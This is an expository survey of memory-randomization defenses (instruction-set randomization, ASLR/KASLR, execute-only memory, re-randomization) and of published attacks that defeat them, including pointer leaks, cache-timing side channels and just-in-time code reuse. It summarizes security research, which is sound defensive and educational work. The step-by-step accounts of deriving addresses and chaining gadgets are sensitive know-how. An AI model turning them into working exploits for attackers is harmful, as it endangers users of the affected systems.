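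Instruction-set randomization encodes a program's instructions and leaves its layout unchanged. Kc, Keromytis and Prevelakis proposed it as a defense against injected code in *Countering Code-Injection Attacks With Instruction-Set Randomization* (2003), before common processors supported W^X in hardware.

A tool encodes each program's instructions by XORing them with that program's secret key, which flips each bit where the key has a 1. XORing with the key again restores the original, and the processor does this as it fetches each instruction, so the program runs normally. If a byte of the key is 5a, a return instruction (c3) is stored in memory as 99, and the processor turns it back into c3. If an attacker who doesn't know the key injects a plain c3, the processor turns it into 99, an unrelated instruction. The program usually crashes after running a few such instructions.

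Kc and colleagues considered a 32-bit key long enough, since guessing it all at once could take 2^32 attempts. But they warned that many useful Intel instructions are only two bytes long, so an attacker might be able to find the key one piece at a time.

*Where's the FEEB?* (Sovarel, Evans and Paul, 2005) shows how an attacker can find the key used to encode a program's instructions. The attack relies on the same weakness as the byte-by-byte attack of Bittau and colleagues, which is that the server gives every replacement worker the same secret. The attacker injects one short instruction, encoded with a guess at the key. A wrong guess usually crashes the worker, while a right one has a harmless effect that the attacker can observe from outside. Depending on the version of the attack, either the server sends its usual reply or the worker enters an endless loop and the connection stays open.

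The attacker then moves to the neighboring byte, using the bytes already found to speed up the search. After the first dozen bytes, each new one took fewer than 24 tries on average.

The endless-loop version recovered 100 bytes of the key in 8,636 tries, which took just over six minutes, and succeeded in all 100 trials. The version that watches for a reply took less than two minutes, but few vulnerabilities are likely to allow it. Recovering 4,096 bytes took 49 minutes. A hundred bytes of the key were enough to run a worm of any length, because Sovarel and colleagues wrote a 98-byte program that runs the rest of the worm a small piece at a time.

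Sovarel and colleagues made the attack much easier by building the vulnerable server themselves and turning off ASLR. The system they attacked, RISE, used a key as long as the program and normally gave each worker a different key for the memory where injected code would go. They had to modify RISE so that the workers shared a key, and concluded that the unmodified version largely resisted their attack. The result is stronger evidence against reusing a key after a crash than against encoding instructions. Choosing a new key after every crash would stop the attack, just as new addresses stop byte-by-byte guessing. A stronger cipher than XOR would also help, but could be too slow to apply to every instruction.

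No commercial processor could decode the instructions produced by instruction-set randomization, so Kc and colleagues used a software emulator. According to figures in Larsen and colleagues' survey, this slowed a file server by 33 percent and made a mail server take about 21 times as long. Hardware support for W^X soon blocked injected code with almost no slowdown. Instruction-set randomization also does not stop code reuse, because the program's own instructions decode correctly wherever the attacker jumps.

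The idea suits interpreted languages better, since software already reads their commands. Kc and colleagues added it to the Perl language with very little slowdown. A later system, SQLrand, appends a secret number to every command word in the database queries that a web application's programmers write. Any command in a user's input lacks the number, so the database rejects the query as a syntax error.

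### Who has used it?

OpenBSD varies the kernel on each machine. A linker joins separately compiled pieces of a program, called object files, into one file. Before 2017, OpenBSD's linker joined the kernel's object files in a fixed order, so every user of a release had the same kernel, according to Slashdot's *OpenBSD Will Get Unique Kernels On Each Reboot*. Since then, OpenBSD has relinked them in a random order after every boot to make the kernel for the next boot. Each machine has the object files, so it can do this without recovering instructions from a finished program.

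isopenbsdsecu.re's *KARL (Kernel Address Randomized Link)* points out that this conflicts with trusted boot, in which a computer starts only a kernel with a valid signature. The machine would have to sign its own new kernel each time, which would largely defeat the purpose of signing. Ordinary users cannot read the new kernel file, but an attacker with a bug that reads arbitrary memory can still find the layout. In 2023 OpenBSD 7.3 began relinking the OpenSSH server at each boot as well, as cypherpunks2 (2023), in *OpenBSD 7.3 released*, noted.

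In 2016, the Tor Project tested function shuffling in the Tor Browser, a version of Firefox that conceals its users' locations. An attacker who exploits a memory bug in the browser can identify the person using it, and the FBI had allegedly done so. *Selfrando* describes a tool that shuffles the browser's code each time it loads. When the developers build the browser, the tool records in the program file the information needed to move its functions. At startup, a small library shuffles the functions before anything else runs, according to Help Net Security's *Tor Project tests new tool for foiling deanonymization attacks*. Every user can therefore download the same file, and the shuffling does not rely on guesses about which bytes are code.

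Selfrando's developers reported a slowdown of less than 1 percent, according to TU Darmstadt's *selfrando hardens the Tor browser*. The Tor Project included selfrando in its hardened releases, which were test versions of the browser. Those releases also included AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors but slows programs considerably.

Film studios want diversity so that one method of breaking copy protection won't work on every player or film. A specification from MovieLabs, the studios' research organization, requires diversity but doesn't prescribe how to achieve it.

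*ΔBreakpad* (Abrath, Coppens and colleagues, 2017) observed that only a few very simple diversification schemes had been widely adopted. Developers generally liked the protection that more advanced schemes offered, but not the trouble they caused in building and supporting software. Larsen and colleagues had found that only two of the studies they surveyed considered compatibility with features such as crash reporting and code signing.

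### The trouble with crash reports

Many programs send their developers a report when they crash. Google's Breakpad, a widely used tool for this, sends the contents of the registers and the stack, along with a list of the loaded libraries. The developers' server combines this report with a symbol file, which matches positions in the program to lines of source code, to work out which functions were active when the program crashed. It then compares the result with earlier reports, so that a thousand crashes from one bug count as one problem.

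ASLR hardly interferes with crash reporting, because the report shows where each library was loaded and the server subtracts that address. Finer randomization causes more trouble. In one of Abrath and colleagues' examples, the instruction 5,500 bytes into a program belongs to line 113 of the source code, in a function named PopLine. If another user's copy has its functions in a different order, the same position may belong to an unrelated function. The server would then attribute the crash to the wrong code, and might count one bug as hundreds. Random padding on the stack also keeps the server from finding the return addresses that show which function called which.

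The developers could store a symbol file for every variant, but programmers on large open-source projects told Abrath and colleagues that the files were too big. The developers could also rebuild a variant whenever it crashed, but that would take a lot of computing power and an exact copy of the original build system, possibly on another company's servers.

Abrath and colleagues instead store the random seeds in each copy of the program, which sends them with its crash reports. The server keeps one ordinary symbol file and uses the seeds to repeat the random choices and work out where everything moved. For function shuffling, a four-byte seed was enough in 17 of 18 test programs.

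NOPs and stack padding were harder to handle on the ARM processors common in phones. Padding can make a distance too large for one instruction to hold, so the compiler adds instructions and uses different registers. The server cannot predict these side effects without repeating much of the compiler's work. Each copy therefore also carries a small correction file, which the server applies after repeating the random choices.

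With all three kinds of randomization, the extra data was at most about 7 kilobytes. Rebuilding the symbol file took the server about 16 times as long as producing an ordinary crash trace, but averaged no more than about three seconds for any of the programs. The prototype was written in Python, and Abrath and colleagues thought it could be made ten times faster.

Developers can thus make crash reporting work, at least for these three schemes, but they have to change the compiler, the build process and the crash server. Those who randomize before distribution would still have to produce a separate patch for every copy.

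## How does a leaked address defeat randomization?

An information leak lets an attacker learn a value the defense needs to keep secret, instead of having to guess it. A single leaked address is often enough to defeat ASLR. Because ASLR moves a library as one block, the attacker can read the distances between its routines from another copy of the same file and use them to calculate the library's other addresses.

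### One subtraction

Suppose an attacker wants to call a library routine that runs commands, and the target program leaks a pointer to another routine in the same library, one that prints text. The table uses invented hexadecimal addresses.

| | Distance from the start of the library | Address in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Print routine (leaked) | 80e50 | 7f3a1c480e50 |
| Start of the library | 0 | 7f3a1c400000 |
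| Routine that runs commands | 50d70 | 7f3a1c450d70 |
| A gadget | 2a3e5 | 7f3a1c42a3e5 |

The attacker subtracts 80e50 from the leaked pointer to get the library's starting address, or base. Adding the distance from the base to any other item in the library gives that item's address. Libraries start on page boundaries, so a correct base ends in three zeros. If the result ends in anything else, the attacker knows the pointer did not lead to the print routine.

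More entropy does not prevent this attack, because subtracting a known offset from a leaked address is as easy with 40 random bits as with 28. Leaking even part of a pointer helps the attacker. If the 28 random bits sit directly above the 12 fixed low bits, the lowest four bytes of the pointer reveal 20 of the random bits and leave only 256 possible addresses. Byte-by-byte guessing works for the same reason, since each byte the attacker confirms is a partial leak. Shuffling the functions within a library breaks the calculation, although an attacker who can leak memory repeatedly may still be able to map the code.

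From the beginning, PaX's developers specified that their formulas for an attack's chance of success apply only when the attacker cannot use the bug to reveal the layout. They also foresaw that bugs that only let an attacker read memory, which few people then considered serious, might become useful for exploiting other bugs. They wrote that a remote attacker who could observe the random bits would not need to care about ASLR at all.

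### Bugs and interfaces that reveal pointers

Many leaks come from bugs that let an attacker read more memory than the programmer intended. Programs store pointers throughout their memory, so even a few dozen extra bytes may include one. AISLE's *CVE-2025-12443* describes a flaw in Chrome's virtual reality support, rated only 4.3 out of 10 for severity, that let a web page read 64 bytes of neighboring heap memory, enough for eight pointers.

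An attacker can read memory this way without crashing anything, so the target may show no sign of an attack. GitHub's *The code that wasn't there* (2023) describes a bug in the graphics processors of many Android phones that exposed old contents of memory to a malicious app. The app could repeat the leak any number of times without disturbing the phone. The researcher used the leak to defeat KASLR, ASLR applied to the operating system's kernel.

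Other leaks come from interfaces that work as their designers intended. According to *Bypassing Windows Kernel Mitigations* (L0ch, 2025), an ordinary program could get the addresses of various kernel objects, along with the kernel's base address, from the system until the 24H2 release of Windows 11. Microsoft has since closed these calls to unprivileged programs. *Exploiting the NT Kernel in 24H2* treats KASLR as trivial to defeat on earlier versions and, in response to the change, looks for a way to find the kernel by timing.

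Diagnostic information can also contain addresses. For example, bazad (2018) noticed that crash logs from different iPhone apps all showed the same value in one processor register. The value was a kernel pointer, and bazad traced its appearance to Meltdown, a processor vulnerability.

An interface may reveal an address without printing it. Project Zero's *Pointer leaks through pointer-keyed data structures* describes such a case in Apple's software for storing and transmitting data. A dictionary is a table that stores each entry in one of several slots, called buckets. Apple's software chose the bucket by dividing a number belonging to the entry by the number of buckets and taking the remainder. For one kind of entry, the entry's number was a memory address. If a program accepted a dictionary from an attacker, rebuilt it and sent it back, the order of the entries could reveal the address's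 remainder.

For example, an address of 1,000 leaves a remainder of 6 with 7 buckets and 10 with 11 buckets. Only one number in every 77 leaves both remainders, and dictionaries of other sizes narrow the possibilities further. The address was inside the block of system libraries that all programs on the device share, so finding it would have revealed the location of the whole block. Jann Horn, who discovered the technique, tested it on a program built for the purpose and did not identify a vulnerable real program. Apple fixed the problem on March 31, 2025, according to SQ Magazine.

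### Regions at fixed distances

A leak from one area of memory may also reveal where another area is. Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll-Ripoll pointed out in *Exploiting Linux and PaX ASLR’s weaknesses on 32- and 64-bit systems* (2016) that Linux and PaX load all of a program's libraries side by side. A leaked address from one library therefore reveals where all the other libraries are.

A leaked address can help an attacker find another region of memory even when the distance between the two is slightly random. On 64-bit Linux, the main program's address has 28 random bits, but the distance from the program to the start of the heap has only 13. An attacker who leaks a heap address has 8,192 possible program addresses to try instead of 268 million. The same leak doesn't help on 32-bit Linux, where the program's own address has only 8 random bits and is easier to guess directly.

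Android's kernel has a more serious weakness, because one region of its address space never moves. The Linux kernel keeps a range of virtual addresses called the linear map, which mirrors the machine's physical memory byte for byte. Anything the kernel stores therefore has an address in the linear map, even if KASLR has given it a random address elsewhere. Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025) reports that the linear map starts at the same virtual address on every Android phone with a 64-bit ARM processor.

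On Google's Pixel phones, the startup software also loads the kernel at the same physical address every time, 65,536 bytes after the start of memory. An attacker can find any piece of kernel data by taking the address where the linear map starts, then adding 65,536 and the data's known distance from the start of the kernel. The resulting address is the same after every reboot. Attackers cannot use this method to find gadgets, because the processor will not execute code through the linear map, but they can read and write the kernel's data there, which is often all they need.

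The kernel stopped randomizing the linear map's address because of a feature that lets a running system add memory. Kernel addresses on Android have only 39 usable bits, and the kernel puts the map as low as possible to leave room for up to 256 gigabytes of memory that nobody is likely to install. The developers could have supported both the feature and randomization, but decided doing so was not worth the work.

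Some other phones, including Samsung's S25, load the kernel at a random physical address, but the fixed map still helps an attacker on them. In a test on a Samsung S23, a program requested about 5 gigabytes of memory after each of 100 reboots and received some of the same physical pages every time. An attacker could put data in one of those pages and know in advance which address the kernel would use for it. The method is less reliable on a phone that has been running for a while.

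Project Zero reported the fixed linear map to the Linux kernel team and the fixed kernel position to Google's Pixel team. Both teams considered the behavior intended. In May 2026, Project Zero (2026) described an exploit for the Pixel 10 that the fixed kernel position made easier. A driver for the phone's video processor let a program map physical memory far beyond the region meant for it. The kernel was always at the same distance from that region, so the program did not have to search for it. Five lines of code were enough to read and write the kernel's memory, and the full exploit took less than a day to write.

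### Timing how the processor looks up an address

A side channel is an indirect effect, such as a difference in timing, that reveals a secret. In *ASLR on the Line*, Gras, Razavi and colleagues (2017) showed that an ordinary script on a web page could use one to find addresses inside the browser.

The script exploits how a processor translates virtual addresses into physical ones. The operating system stores the translations in page tables, and on the Intel processor in the main experiments, a lookup goes through four levels of tables. At each level, nine bits of the address select one of 512 entries, which leads to the table for the next level. Anyone who knows which four entries the processor used therefore knows the address of the page.

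The script cannot read these tables, but the processor keeps recently used parts of them in the same cache as ordinary data. The cache stores memory in 64-byte lines. Each line holds eight table entries, so a table fills 64 lines. The script reads a lot of other data to push out the lines at one of the 64 positions, then times an access to the target address. If the access is slow, the lookup probably needed a line at that position. Trying all 64 positions reveals which lines the lookup used, which gives six of the nine bits at each level.

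To find the other three bits, the script accesses the pages that follow the target. For example, if the target uses entry 500, in a line that holds entries 496 to 503, the fourth page after it uses entry 504, the first entry in the next line. The script detects that the lookup switches lines at the fourth page, so the target's entry must be four places before the first entry of the next line.

At the higher levels each entry covers much more memory, so the script needs a block that crosses a boundary between lines. At the third level these boundaries are 8 gigabytes apart. Chrome unintentionally made this easier by placing every large block at a new random address to defend against a different kind of attack. The script could keep requesting 2-gigabyte blocks until one crossed a boundary.

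In Firefox, the attack by Gras and colleagues reduced 28 bits of uncertainty to one bit in all ten trials. It found the last bit in six trials and got it wrong in two. Finding the addresses of both data and code took about 150 seconds. In Chrome, the attack recovered 33 of the 35 random bits of a heap address in eight of ten trials, in about 11 seconds. Versions written in C worked on all 11 Intel, AMD and ARM processor types tested, although two bits remained unknown on the older ARM designs.

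Browser makers had already reduced the precision of the clocks available to scripts to stop timing attacks. Gras and colleagues got around this by building their own clocks from other browser features. Removing every possible clock is difficult, and some side channels do not need one. *Memory DisOrder* (2026) describes a side channel that affects most mainstream processors and relies on the order in which they carry out memory operations. Its experiments used the channel to identify running applications and pass hidden messages, but did not recover addresses.

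Defenders could also give each program its own part of the cache, which would slow the system down, or give page tables a separate cache, which would make processors more expensive. Software could monitor for the attack's unusual memory activity, but it might raise false alarms or miss attacks. Gras and colleagues concluded that nobody should rely on ASLR as a first line of defense. Their evidence supports this for browsers and other programs that run untrusted code, but it is much weaker for a server that accepts only data, because the attack requires precise control over memory accesses on the target machine.

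### Finding the kernel in milliseconds

KASLR has far less entropy than ASLR for ordinary programs. On 64-bit Intel machines, Linux places the kernel at one of 512 positions, spaced 2 megabytes apart within a gigabyte, which gives only nine bits of entropy. But a wrong guess can crash the whole machine, and the kernel gets a new position when the machine restarts. Timing attacks avoid these crashes.

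The attack in *Demoting Security via Exploitation of Cache Demote Operation* (2025) uses an Intel instruction that advises the processor to move data to a slower cache. An ordinary program can apply this instruction to a kernel address without causing an error, and the instruction finishes faster if the kernel has memory there. The program times the instruction at all 512 possible positions. In one run, positions 409 to 430 were fast, so the kernel started at position 409. Over 1,000 attacks on Ubuntu 24.04, the method found the kernel 99.8 percent of the time and took 2.49 milliseconds on average.

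A common countermeasure, kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), removes most of the kernel from the page tables that the processor uses while running an ordinary program. A small part must remain so that programs can call the kernel, and attackers can look for that part instead. Another proposal, FLARE, fills the unused kernel addresses with dummy pages so that occupied and empty positions take the same time to probe. Chip makers could also add random delays to the instruction that attackers time.

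An attacker who knows where the kernel starts still doesn't know the addresses of objects the kernel creates as it runs. In *When Good Kernel Defenses Go Bad* (Maar, Giner and colleagues, 2025), the attacker finds these through the translation lookaside buffer, a small cache of recent address translations. The kernel handles most of its memory in 2-megabyte pages, so a cached translation normally gives only a rough location. Maar and colleagues examined 127 kernel defenses and found three that make the kernel use 4-kilobyte pages for certain objects, which lets an attacker locate them much more precisely.

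The attacks by Maar and colleagues took between 0.3 and 17.8 seconds on Intel processors from the 8th to the 14th generation, with almost no false results on an idle machine and about 7 percent on a heavily loaded one. Kernel page-table isolation (KPTI) was inactive on these processors. They argue that one of the three defenses, which moves the kernel's stacks to a separate region, makes the system less secure overall.

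Maar, in *From KernelSnitch to Practical msg_msg/pipe_buffer Heap KASLR Leaks*, found another way to locate kernel objects using only software. A table in the Linux kernel assigned entries to buckets based partly on a secret address, as Apple's dictionaries did, and partly on a value that the program supplied. Maar's program puts thousands of entries in one bucket, then tries other values and times the kernel's response. A slow response means that the value belongs to the crowded bucket.

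The program then calculates which secret addresses would put all the slow values in that bucket. On one version of Linux there were about 2^35.5 candidates. With 4,096 buckets, each additional match leaves about one candidate in 4,096, so four matches are normally enough. The program does this search without sending any guesses to the kernel. The complete attack was more than 98 percent reliable on desktop Linux, and it worked on Android after some adjustments. Linux 6.16 added a way to choose the bucket without the secret address, but an unprivileged program can switch it off.

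### Does the attacker need a second bug?

Defenders of ASLR reply that needing a leak makes attacks harder. A bug that lets an attacker overwrite memory often reveals no addresses, so the attacker needs a second bug to get one. Fixing either bug then stops the attack.

A Windows flaw that Microsoft patched in January 2026, CVE-2026-20805, shows the value of such a second bug. It only revealed an address in a Windows component's memory. Its severity score was only 5.5, but attackers were already using it when the patch came out, according to Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, January 2026 Edition* (2026). Zero Day Initiative's *The January 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) suggests that they combined it with another bug to run their own code, since a known address makes such an attack reliable. Microsoft's researchers found the flaw, but the company does not appear to have described the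 attacks, according to SecurityWeek, so the rest of the chain is unconfirmed.

Sometimes one bug is enough, as in Groß's attack on iMessage, which used the same flaw to find the address of the iPhone's libraries and to take control. Attackers can also use one leak with several other bugs. Windows and macOS keep shared libraries at the same addresses until the next reboot, so an address leaked from one program may help with an attack on another.

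The argument is weakest against a local attacker, who can already run code on the target's hardware. This attacker might control a malicious app or a script on a web page, or might have broken into a low-privilege program and want control of the whole machine. A side channel can replace the second bug. Gras and colleagues demonstrated this by putting an old memory-corruption bug back into 64-bit Firefox. Exploiting it would normally have required a separate leak, but a cache attack supplied the addresses. This leak comes from the way processors cache page tables, so a patch would not remove it as it would an ordinary leak.

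Project Zero no longer considers KASLR an effective barrier to local attackers, but still values it against remote ones, who usually cannot make the precise measurements that timing attacks require. Researchers have used these attacks on KASLR in working exploits, including some submitted to Google's bug bounty program. As of November 2025, however, neither Project Zero nor Google's threat intelligence group had seen real attackers use a hardware side channel to defeat KASLR on Android. Attackers may have found the technique too difficult, or may not have needed it while the linear map stayed at a fixed address.

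## How does just-in-time code reuse work, and what was tried against it?

Shuffling a library's functions prevents an attacker from calculating all their addresses from a single leak. *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (Snow, Monrose and colleagues, 2013) showed that shuffling does not stop an attacker who can repeat the leak. The attacker reads the program's code while it runs, finds gadgets in it and, still on the victim's machine, assembles them into an attack, so there is no need to predict where the gadgets are. The paper called this method JIT-ROP, for just-in-time return-oriented programming. Return-oriented programming means chaining gadgets that end in return instructions.

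### From one pointer to a working attack

JIT-ROP requires one pointer to code, which programs often store in heap objects, and a bug that lets the attacker read memory at any chosen address as often as needed. Exploits against ordinary ASLR already needed almost the same things. The attacker must also be able to run a search on the victim's machine. Browsers make this easy because they run the scripts on any page a user visits, and some document readers run scripts too.

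The search has to avoid unused memory, because trying to read it crashes the program. A 32-bit Windows program can address up to 3 gigabytes but typically uses less than a few hundred megabytes, so an attacker who guessed addresses would soon cause a crash. JIT-ROP follows the program's own references instead:

1. The first pointer shows that the 4,096-byte page it leads to is in use, so the script reads that whole page.
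2. The script translates the bytes into instructions and looks for calls and jumps, which lead to code on other pages. Some contain the destination directly, while others go through a table of addresses in other libraries, which the script also reads. It then searches each new page in the same way.
3. Along the way, the script looks for calls to two common Windows functions. One loads a library and the other looks up a function by name, so together they give the attacker access to the rest of the system's functions.
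4. The script collects gadgets and sorts them by what they do, such as loading a value or adding two numbers.
5. The attacker has written the goal of the attack as a short program. A small compiler inside the script translates it into a chain of whatever gadgets the search has found.
6. The script uses a memory-corruption bug to make the processor start the chain.

*Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the second step. The attacker starts with a pointer to the hexadecimal address 11f95c4. The last three digits are the position within the page, so the page runs from 11f9000 to 11f9fff. The attacker reads this page and finds references to 11fb410 and 11fcff4, which are on two other pages, and those pages contain references to more pages.

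Code pages are connected well enough for this to work from most starting points. Snow and colleagues tried starting from each of the 7,398 code pages in a saved copy of Internet Explorer 8's memory. More than half led to over 300 pages of code, and 78 percent led to enough gadgets for a complete attack. They also timed complete attacks that opened the Windows calculator, a harmless way to prove control.

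| Target | How the script read memory | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 8 | A real flaw | 22.5 seconds |
| Internet Explorer 10 | A text-formatting flaw in a test plugin | 15.4 seconds |
| Internet Explorer 10 | A function in the plugin that returned any byte | 2.3 seconds |
| A small document reader | A flaw added for the test | Just under 10 seconds |

Most of the difference came from how fast the script could read memory. It read 3.3 pages a second in Internet Explorer 8 and 84 in the fastest test. Only the first attack used a real flaw, and that exploit depended on arranging objects in a certain order on the heap. Randomizing that order in the browser would have blocked the exploit, but attacks that use text-formatting flaws do not need the arrangement.

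### Reading the variant instead of predicting it

JIT-ROP's script can read the order of a library's functions from memory, so it does not have to guess how a compiler has arranged them. If the compiler has also reassigned registers or swapped instructions, the script finds different gadgets.

Snow and colleagues tested JIT-ROP against a tool that reorders and replaces instructions in compiled programs. The tool's developers had reported that it eliminated about 10 percent of useful gadgets and probably broke another 80 percent. But JIT-ROP found slightly more gadgets in 52 randomized libraries than in the originals, because the changes that destroyed old gadgets also created new ones.

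Programs crashed after the tool had randomized them, so instead of running a full attack, the researchers loaded the libraries into a test program and searched a saved copy of its memory. A randomizer could also change the fixed instruction patterns that JIT-ROP used to recognize calls to system functions. Snow and colleagues expected looser patterns to solve that problem.

More extreme randomization may still help. Ahmed and colleagues tested a tool that scatters a program's individual instructions, and found that it removed up to 90 percent of the gadgets JIT-ROP could use. The remaining gadgets were of too few kinds to allow arbitrary computation. Scattering probably removes gadgets by separating the consecutive instructions they need. But the count left out gadgets that begin in the middle of an instruction, so a real attacker might have found more.

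### Code that the processor can run but nobody can read

W^X prevents a program from writing to its code pages but normally still allows it to read them. Execute-only memory removes read permission too. The processor can run instructions from an execute-only page, but any attempt to read the page as data causes an error, so JIT-ROP fails at its first step, reading the code.

Attackers can still read the stack and heap, which contain return addresses and pointers to functions. An attacker can learn the layout from these pointers without reading any code, according to InfoconDB's summary of the conference talk *Return to Where?*. To prevent this, *Readactor* (Crane, Liebchen and colleagues, 2015) combined execute-only memory with a way of hiding the pointers.

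Readactor replaces each visible code pointer with the address of a trampoline, a short piece of execute-only code that jumps to the real destination. Suppose a function is at address 7000 and its trampoline is at 3000. The heap contains only 3000, and when the program calls that address, the trampoline jumps to 7000. An attacker can read the 3000 but not the jump instruction. Readactor also places the trampolines in a random order unrelated to the order of the functions.

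### Using a pointer without knowing where it leads

Two years later, Rudd, Skowyra and colleagues, including six of Readactor's eight authors, got around this defense in *Address-Oblivious Code Reuse* (2017). Their attack calls a function's trampoline, which has the same effect as calling the function, so the attacker does not need the function's address.

The attacker must first find out which trampoline belongs to which function. A program stores pointers to the same functions at the same stages of execution, whatever their addresses are. The attacker can therefore run an unprotected copy, note which function's pointer is in a certain place at a certain stage, and read that place in the victim's memory at the same stage.

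The stack changes too quickly to read easily, so Rudd and colleagues froze the part of the program whose stack they wanted to read. Threads are parts of a program that run at the same time, and they use shared variables called locks to make one another wait. An attacker who overwrites a lock can make one thread wait indefinitely and use another thread to read its stack.

To find the nginx web server's pointer to the function that opens files, the researchers requested a file with an unusual name. They then let the frozen thread advance one system call at a time until the name appeared on its stack, which took fewer than 50 stops on average. Freezing the thread makes the search easier but is not essential, since about 12 of 2,500 snapshots taken of a running server over ten seconds caught the right moment.

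The attacker can run several functions in sequence by using a loop already in the program. In nginx, worker threads take tasks from a list, and each task includes a function pointer and an argument. If the attacker adds false tasks, nginx calls the chosen functions one after another. It also loads each argument into the correct register, so randomizing the registers does not stop the attack.

Rudd and colleagues built two such exploits for nginx and one for Apache, and all three took control with Readactor fully enabled. One of the nginx exploits also copied a page of execute-only code into a file on the website, using a kind of memory transfer that ignores page permissions. The attacker could then download the file and search it for gadgets.

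These attacks require a lot of access. Rudd and colleagues assumed the attacker could read and write any memory the page permissions allowed. The first nginx exploit also needed the server to use a thread pool, which is not the default, although they described it as very common. The attacker must also find suitable whole functions, which is more restrictive than choosing gadgets of a few instructions. But Rudd and colleagues saw a basic difficulty for any defense that randomizes only code, because a program must be able to read its own pointers.

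Berlakovich and Brunthaler (2023) replied in *R2C* that this problem rules out diversifying code alone, but not software diversity that also covers data. Their system diversifies both and adds booby-trapped pointers to catch attackers who try to reuse them. It slowed standard benchmark programs by 6.6 to 8.5 percent.

### A race between the leak and the next move

Re-randomization takes a different approach. It lets attackers read the layout but changes it before they can use what they have learned.

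Suppose a program moves its code every T seconds, and an attack takes A seconds from the first leak to the use of the leaked addresses. If A is at least as long as T, the code always moves before the attack finishes. If A is shorter and the attack starts at a random moment, the chance that the code stays in place long enough is 1 - A/T. The table applies this formula to two of the JIT-ROP attacks and to a simpler attack, in which a distant attacker leaks one address and immediately sends back an exploit that uses it. The simpler attack takes one network round trip, assumed to be 25 milliseconds, which is about the time a signal needs to travel 2,500 kilometers each way through optical fiber.

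| Attack | Time needed | Code moves every 5 s | Every 1 s | Every 50 ms | Every 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leaked address | 25 ms | 99.5% | 97.5% | 50% | 0 |
| Fastest JIT-ROP test | 2.3 s | 54% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JIT-ROP in Internet Explorer 8 | 22.5 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who can tell when the code moves can improve the odds by starting just after a move. Any attack shorter than the interval between moves will then finish before the next one.

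Early re-randomization slowed programs considerably and still left attackers enough time to use a leaked address. According to Snow and colleagues, a 2012 system by Giuffrida and colleagues slowed programs by nearly 50 percent when it re-randomized them every second and by over 10 percent when it did so every five seconds. They expected such slowdowns to make the approach impractical. Bigelow, Hobson and colleagues argued in *Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures* (2015) that even one second was too long, because a remote attacker could leak an address and send the exploit within that time, even if this took several round trips.

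Their own system, TASR, moves a program's code just before the program accepts its first input after any output, rather than on a timer. It uses this schedule because a remote attacker can learn about a program only from its output and can attack it only through its input. If a server's reply contains a leaked address, the code will have moved by the time the server reads the attacker's next request. A program that calculates for an hour without communicating does not have to move its code during that time.

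TASR must correct every stored pointer to a running program's code when it moves the program, a task PaX's developers had considered infeasible. Bigelow and colleagues modified a compiler to record where these pointers are. The record must be exact because a missed pointer will eventually crash the program, and a number mistaken for a pointer will corrupt its data.

TASR also moves the code whenever a program forks, so a server's worker processes no longer share a layout. This defeats the byte-by-byte guessing attack of Bittau and colleagues. When Bigelow and colleagues ran a version of that attack against nginx, it assembled an address that no longer led to any code, and its search from there found nothing.

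TASR slowed 11 benchmark programs by 2.1 percent on average and 10.1 percent at worst. But these programs spend most of their time calculating and seldom send or receive data. TASR moved the code of eight of them six times or fewer, and it moved the code of the program that slowed most only twice. The benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how much frequent moves would slow a program. TASR might have to move a busy web server's code at every request, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledged that their benchmarks did not measure the full overhead for such programs.

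*Shuffler* (Williams-King, Gobieski and colleagues, 2016) returned to moving code on a timer but cut the interval to between 20 and 50 milliseconds. Published JIT-ROP attacks took between 2.3 and 378 seconds, so even at a 50-millisecond interval the code would move 46 times during the fastest of them.

Shuffler replaces function pointers with positions in a hidden table, so when a function moves, Shuffler changes one table entry instead of every copy of the pointer. It encrypts return addresses separately. A background thread prepares the next layout while the program keeps working. The program pauses only to update the return addresses on its stack, which takes about 0.06 milliseconds out of every 20.

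Shuffler slowed standard benchmarks by 14.9 percent when it moved code every 50 milliseconds. It needed no changes to the compiler or the kernel, but it broke some features, including C++ exceptions (a common way of handling errors). It also had no way to pause the program if a shuffle took too long, so it could not guarantee the 50-millisecond interval.

Ahmed and colleagues measured how quickly JIT-ROP could collect useful sets of gadgets from 17 applications. The fastest times were between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, depending on the set, and the researchers proposed these as upper limits for the interval between re-randomizations.

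The time limits could become much shorter, because the attack spent about 85 percent of its time analyzing code and only 15 percent reading it. If an attacker made the analysis ten times faster, the 1.5-second attack would take about a third of a second. Moving the code every second would then no longer reliably stop the attack, but moving the code every 50 milliseconds still would.

Ahmed and colleagues hoped to test six re-randomization tools but could use only Shuffler. The others, including TASR, were unavailable to them, would not compile, or would not run properly.

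Researchers have more recently tried to reduce the overhead of re-randomization. Jelesnianski (2022) argued that systems such as Shuffler scale poorly because they depend on background threads or timers. Jelesnianski's system, Mardu, re-randomizes on demand instead. It slowed standard benchmarks by 5.5 percent and nginx by 4.4 percent.

*Preshuf* (Balint, 2025), a master's thesis written with Huawei, shuffles a program's functions before the program starts. A background process repeatedly shuffles the functions in the stored program file and encrypts the result, in a part of the processor isolated from the main operating system. When a user opens the program, a small loader only has to decrypt the latest version. For larger programs on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, inexpensive computer, the delay could be less than a quarter of the time shuffling takes.

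Preshuf does not move a program while it is running, so a leaked address stays valid until the program restarts, which for a server may be weeks later. Preshuf makes it harder to reuse knowledge from one run in the next, but a JIT-ROP attack takes only a few seconds within a single run.

### Attacks that do not depend on what moves

Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, described the hope behind moving-target defense that by the time an attacker has studied a system and built an exploit, the system may have changed enough to break it. They found the idea promising but wrote that its effect on security was not yet clearly understood.

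Re-randomization works only if the attack depends on something that changes and the attacker needs it for longer than it stays the same. It is therefore most effective against attacks that build up knowledge over several steps, such as JIT-ROP and byte-by-byte guessing. It only doubles the work of guessing a whole address at once.

TASR moves each block of code as a whole, so the layout within a block doesn't change. An attacker can therefore still redirect a pointer to nearby code by overwriting the pointer's last byte or two. Bigelow and colleagues suggested also shuffling the code within each block.

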